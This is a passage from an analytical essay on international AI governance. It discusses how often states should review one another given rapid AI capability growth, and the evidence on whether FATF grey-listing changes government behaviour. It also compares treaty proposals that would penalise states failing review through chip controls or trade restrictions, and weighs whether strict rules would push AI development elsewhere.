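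The Working Group gives a state two years to report on its recommendations. Two years is reasonable for a bribery law, but AI changes much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon, which METR uses to measure progress, is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person.

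If t is the number of months between two reviews, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6).

| Time between reviews | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| **6 months** | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| **12 months** | 3.3 | 10 times |
| **24 months** | 6.7 | 102 times |

METR estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. Two years of growth at this rate would raise that to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The trend may not last that long, and a model with a time horizon a hundred times longer is not necessarily a hundred times more dangerous. But even if each doubling took twice as long, time horizons would still grow tenfold in two years. By the time a follow-up report confirmed that an institute had adopted the recommended tests, those tests might no longer reveal much about the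 newest models.

The Council of Europe's convention is slower still. If it took effect in mid-2027, the first national reports would not be due until mid-2029.

The parties could check different facts at different intervals rather than hold full reviews more often, because governments are already tired of the reviews they have. Laws and budgets change slowly, so a full review every two years would be enough to cover them. Institutes could update their lists of tested models every quarter, which should take a few hours if they keep good records. Once a year, a small group of specialists could check whether the tests were still adequate.

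Events could trigger additional reviews. The Call for Control proposes an institution that would convene states when AI passes capability thresholds. The convention's conference must meet if a majority of its parties request it. Other sensible triggers are a serious incident, the release of a model that the national institute has not tested, and a government's decision to close its institute or cut its powers. The APRM already allows special reviews when a country shows signs of a crisis.

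The threshold for triggering a review would determine how often reviews happen. At METR's rate, a review after every doubling of time horizons would mean more than three a year for each country with a leading developer. A review after every tenfold increase would mean about one a year, which examiners could probably manage.

Event-triggered reviews also have to be fast. The Working Group adopted its repeat review of Britain 22 months after the BAE investigation ended. At the current rate, AI time horizons would grow almost seventyfold in that time. A better procedure might give two examiners a week to send questions and the government three weeks to answer. The other parties would receive a short written finding within 60 days of the event. The finding would be rougher than a full country report, so it should cover only the event and leave everything else to the next regular review.

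The most important trigger for a review is a model passing a dangerous threshold, but it is also the hardest to use, because this may happen inside a company months before the model's release, when only the developer knows. The Paris signatories recognised the value of sharing early signs of serious harm, but they did not promise to report them. Until governments require developers to report within days when a model passes such a threshold, and promise to tell one another, a review that depends on this trigger will usually start too late.

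## Consequences for states that fail a review

Publicity alone can change what a government does, but the record is discouraging. South Africa's president called an accurate finding untrue, and Britain rewrote its bribery law only after a scandal and a warning that its companies might face extra checks. In the example of two states and one rule, a government enforces the rule only if the chance of exposure, multiplied by the loss from exposure, is large enough. Good examiners and outside evidence make exposure more likely. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has probably gone furthest in increasing the loss from exposure.

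The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Its members at first rejected blacklists in favour of peer review, but they started to name deficient jurisdictions in 2000 and have revised the procedure several times since.

### Getting onto the lists, and off them

The FATF and its regional counterparts have examined each country about once every ten years in a "mutual evaluation". A team of experts reads the country's laws, visits the country and drafts a report, which members discuss in plenary before publication. The team grades the country's "technical compliance" with 40 recommendations, mostly by whether the right laws and institutions exist, and its "effectiveness" on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. These two sets of grades correspond roughly to implementation and compliance, because neither measures how much money criminals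 launder.

In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, any of these results led to a closer review:

- one of the two lowest grades on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations
- one of the two lowest grades on at least three of six core recommendations
- the lowest grade on at least six of the 11 outcomes
- one of the two lowest grades on at least nine outcomes, including the lowest on at least two

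The country then usually had a year to improve before the members decided whether to list it.

Countries on the grey list have promised to fix their weaknesses by agreed dates and must report on their progress (FATF, 2026). The black list is for countries that pose a high risk and have not done enough. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting financial dealings with them. It asks only for enhanced due diligence for Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

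Monaco's case shows how a country gets off the FATF's grey list. The FATF listed Monaco in June 2024 and provisionally approved its reforms two years later. *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026) reported that Monaco still had to undergo an on-site assessment. The FATF removed it in October 2026, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reported that the FATF warned Vietnam about slow reform at the same meeting.

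### Listing and new laws

The political scientist Julia Morse argues that the lists work through banks. A listed country looks riskier, so foreign banks move money elsewhere, and the government changes its laws to get the money back. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she found support for both steps. Using data on 39 countries from 2010 to 2015, ten of them listed, she estimated that bank inflows to listed countries fell by about 15 percent. She also found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

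The legal result is good evidence that listing speeds up implementation, but weaker evidence that financial losses were the reason. A listed government also gets an action plan, deadlines and regular questions from the FATF, any of which might lead it to pass a new law. Listed countries also have more laws left to pass, because the FATF lists countries whose laws have gaps. Morse's later book is more persuasive about motives, because it describes industry groups and officials in the Philippines and Thailand who pushed for reform out of fear of the lists.

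### How much money leaves

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which had been on the grey list. Many other things affect capital flows, such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating, so Kida and Paetzold began with 2,842 possible control variables. They narrowed these down with lasso, a machine-learning method that keeps the variables that best predict an outcome and discards the rest. They ran it once to predict capital inflows and once to predict listing, then controlled for every variable that either run had kept. This reduces the risk of overlooking something that affects both listing and inflows.

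They estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would therefore receive about $1.9 billion less per quarter around the time of listing.

Even so, the estimate is suspiciously large, since only one in four such economies had a bigger quarterly drop during the global financial crisis. Listings made up 0.7 percent of the observations, so a few countries with other troubles could have strongly influenced the result. The estimate shrinks to 4.8 percent when the window is narrowed from three quarters on either side of the FATF's announcement to one. Money leaving the listed countries also fell, which offset part of the loss.

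In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) question whether the lists affect financial flows at all. In a later version of their research, they reran Morse's bank analysis, which had only 656 observations because of gaps in the economic data. Dropping the incomplete control variables gave them 2,680 observations, and the estimated fall in bank money shrank from about 15 percent to less than 3 percent, which could have been chance. A newer method also showed no clear effect on bank money, investment or World Bank aid, but it is imprecise with so few listed countries. Its quarterly results for banks are compatible with anything from a fall of about 35 percent to a rise of about 26 percent.

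A more recent estimate lies in between. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found that listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same example. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when the FATF published its decision. A country's slower-moving problems cannot easily explain this drop, so it is probably the best evidence that listing itself reduces inflows. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after delisting, probably because banks find it expensive to rebuild relationships they have ended.

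Listing could influence governments even if it did them no harm. Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed people who help banks check their clients and found that the FATF's lists are a small part of what banks look at. A questionnaire from a group of large global banks has 107 questions about a client and doesn't mention the lists. But officials believe that listing is ruinous and act accordingly. In the example of two states, c is the loss that a government expects, so a mistaken fear of a large loss has the same effect as a justified one until some government defies a listing and finds that the loss is small.

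### Objections and the FATF's reply

Governments may be reforming only on paper. None of these studies measures whether criminals launder less money, and Lagarda and Verastegui say that theirs does not. In an earlier field experiment, researchers posed as suspicious clients and asked banks around the world for services. Mentioning the FATF did not significantly change how the banks responded, and banks in the leading financial powers were among the least compliant. The FATF's new round of evaluations puts more weight on how well the rules work in practice, which should help if examiners are willing to give low grades.

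Listing can also hurt people who have no influence over financial regulation. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. When foreign banks withdraw, importers may lose trade credit and families may pay more to receive money from abroad. Seven of the 22 jurisdictions in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (June 2026) were on the UN's list of least developed countries.

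In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria in response to such complaints. It now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion in assets. It leaves the least developed countries alone unless it finds that they pose a significant risk, and then gives them two years to improve instead of one. The changes apply to the new round of evaluations, so their effect on the list will be gradual. The FATF still listed Laos and Nepal four months after announcing them.

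The changes may also help with the complaint that the FATF is lenient towards powerful states. No G20 country was among the 22 in June, but this is weak evidence of leniency because richer countries can afford better regulators. Two G20 members, Turkey and South Africa, have each spent more than two years on the grey list. Russia is a clearer example of leniency. The FATF suspended its membership in 2023 but has put it on neither list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Listing requires agreement among governments, and some want to keep doing business with Russia.

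### AI proposals that borrow the model

Two proposals from 2023 adapted this system to AI. Ho and colleagues used the FATF as one model for an organisation that would monitor how jurisdictions regulate advanced AI. They suggested making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on taking part. States could also restrict imports of AI from countries the organisation had not certified, much as they refuse flights from countries the International Civil Aviation Organization has not certified.

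*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new International AI Organization that would certify countries, while national regulators would continue to deal with companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could also monitor companies for countries that lacked the staff to do so.

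The proposal's best idea deals with governments that want others to bear the cost of enforcement. To keep its own certificate, a country would have to impose the trade restrictions on any state that failed a review. This could deter small countries from buying from failing states. But if a major economy kept buying from them, the others would have to restrict trade with it too or admit that the rule was optional.

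The import ban would also be very hard to apply. A customs officer inspecting a car could not tell whether an uncertified model had helped to write its software. A ban on the AI services themselves would be easier to enforce but would put less pressure on the failing state.

Later drafts rely more on controlling chips. *Keep the Future Human*, first published in 2023, proposes that signatories restrict other countries' access to advanced hardware and give one another technical support. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have states report large concentrations of chips, but leaves the rules for independent evaluators to later negotiations. The most demanding draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a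 research organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. It would have states ban the largest training runs, impose sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt forbidden projects.

| Proposal | Who reviews | What a failing state or outsider loses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ho and colleagues** | An international organisation monitors jurisdictions | AI technology, computing power and possibly export markets | AI users and exporters in that state |
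| **Trager and colleagues** | An international organisation certifies jurisdictions | Export markets and specialised chips | Its exporters and AI developers, and importers in certified states |
| ***Keep the Future Human*** | An international agency receives reports on computing | Advanced chips | Its AI developers, and chip makers that lose customers |
| **Scher and colleagues** | A technical body under a council led by the United States and China | Chips, chipmaking inputs, trade and travel | Its economy, but also AI companies and investors in participating states |

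Basing the penalty on chip control instead of certification makes it easier to apply, because few companies make advanced chips and officials can track them. But this change also gives more power to the states that control the chips, whose own AI development most needs review.

### Penalties for the states that lead

Countries that need foreign banks fear the FATF's lists. A country that hosts rented data centres but makes no chips would have similar reasons to fear failing an AI review. The United States and China would have less reason to worry, because they dominate AI computing and many other countries depend on their models.

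Other states do have some leverage over the leading AI states. American companies design most of the advanced chips, but factories in Taiwan make many of them with Dutch machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory make supplies conditional on how well the United States supervises its developers, but both rely on American protection, and a cut in supplies would hurt their own companies. China is already subject to American, Japanese and Dutch controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, so chips would give it a reason to pass a review only if passing restored some of its access.

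Export markets are a more realistic source of pressure on the leading states, if enough countries act together. Suppose weak supervision is worth $20 billion a year to a country whose AI companies earn $40 billion a year abroad. If $30 billion of that comes from certified states, and those states are certain to exclude the companies, the country loses more than it gains from weak supervision. If examiners detect weak supervision only half the time, the expected loss falls to $15 billion, which is less than the gain. The loss is also $15 billion if detection is certain but certified states buy only that much.

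A state that threatens to ban models from a country that failed its review might not follow through, because the ban would take a leading model away from its own hospitals and software companies. A smaller penalty is more believable: certified states could run extra tests on that country's models, so its developers would have to wait longer to sell them. This resembles enhanced due diligence in banking, and a careful developer in a badly supervised country could still reach its customers. Some of the necessary procedures and rules may already exist. The World Internet Conference includes compliance reviews and market-access rules for cross-border AI services in its measures of a country's AI governance.

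Withholding cooperation on safety from a state that fails a review would be a mistake. A regulator that failed because it had too few engineers would learn even less if other institutes stopped sharing tests and incident reports with it. People in other countries would still be exposed to the models it supervises.

### Would development move elsewhere?

Strict rules could also cause leakage, where development shifts to countries with weaker rules, as may have happened with the anti-bribery convention. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up if both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt worldwide. These estimates are for a complete halt. A month of safety tests would give a developer much less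 reason to move, especially if moving meant losing its chips or its customers.

Development could escape the rules in several ways. A company could train a model in a foreign data centre, or customers could switch to developers in countries with weaker rules. When American controls covered chip shipments to China but not remote access, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad. A company could also stay where it is and do the work under a defence contract. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their scheme, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security are common.

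Leakage could be smaller than these examples suggest, because outsiders often copy the leading developers' methods or train on their models' answers. If strict rules slowed the leaders, outsiders would have less to copy and might slow down too.

There is little direct evidence about leakage in AI, and a rise in outsiders' share of computing power would not prove it. Suppose participating states' computing power grows from 80 to 100 units after the rules begin, while outsiders' grows from 20 to 50. The outsiders' share rises from 20 to 33 percent. But if outsiders were already on course to reach 40 units because their electricity was cheaper, the rules account for at most 10 units of outsiders' 30-unit increase.

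A better study would compare similar companies before and after the rules took effect, as Jensen and Malesky did in Vietnam. If rules cause leakage, covered developers should move more of their training abroad than developers whose home rules did not change. Developers outside the rules should gain the most customers where their models are close substitutes for the regulated ones, and those gains should begin after the rules take effect in each country. Researchers would need to know where companies trained their models before the rules began, so governments should collect that data in advance.
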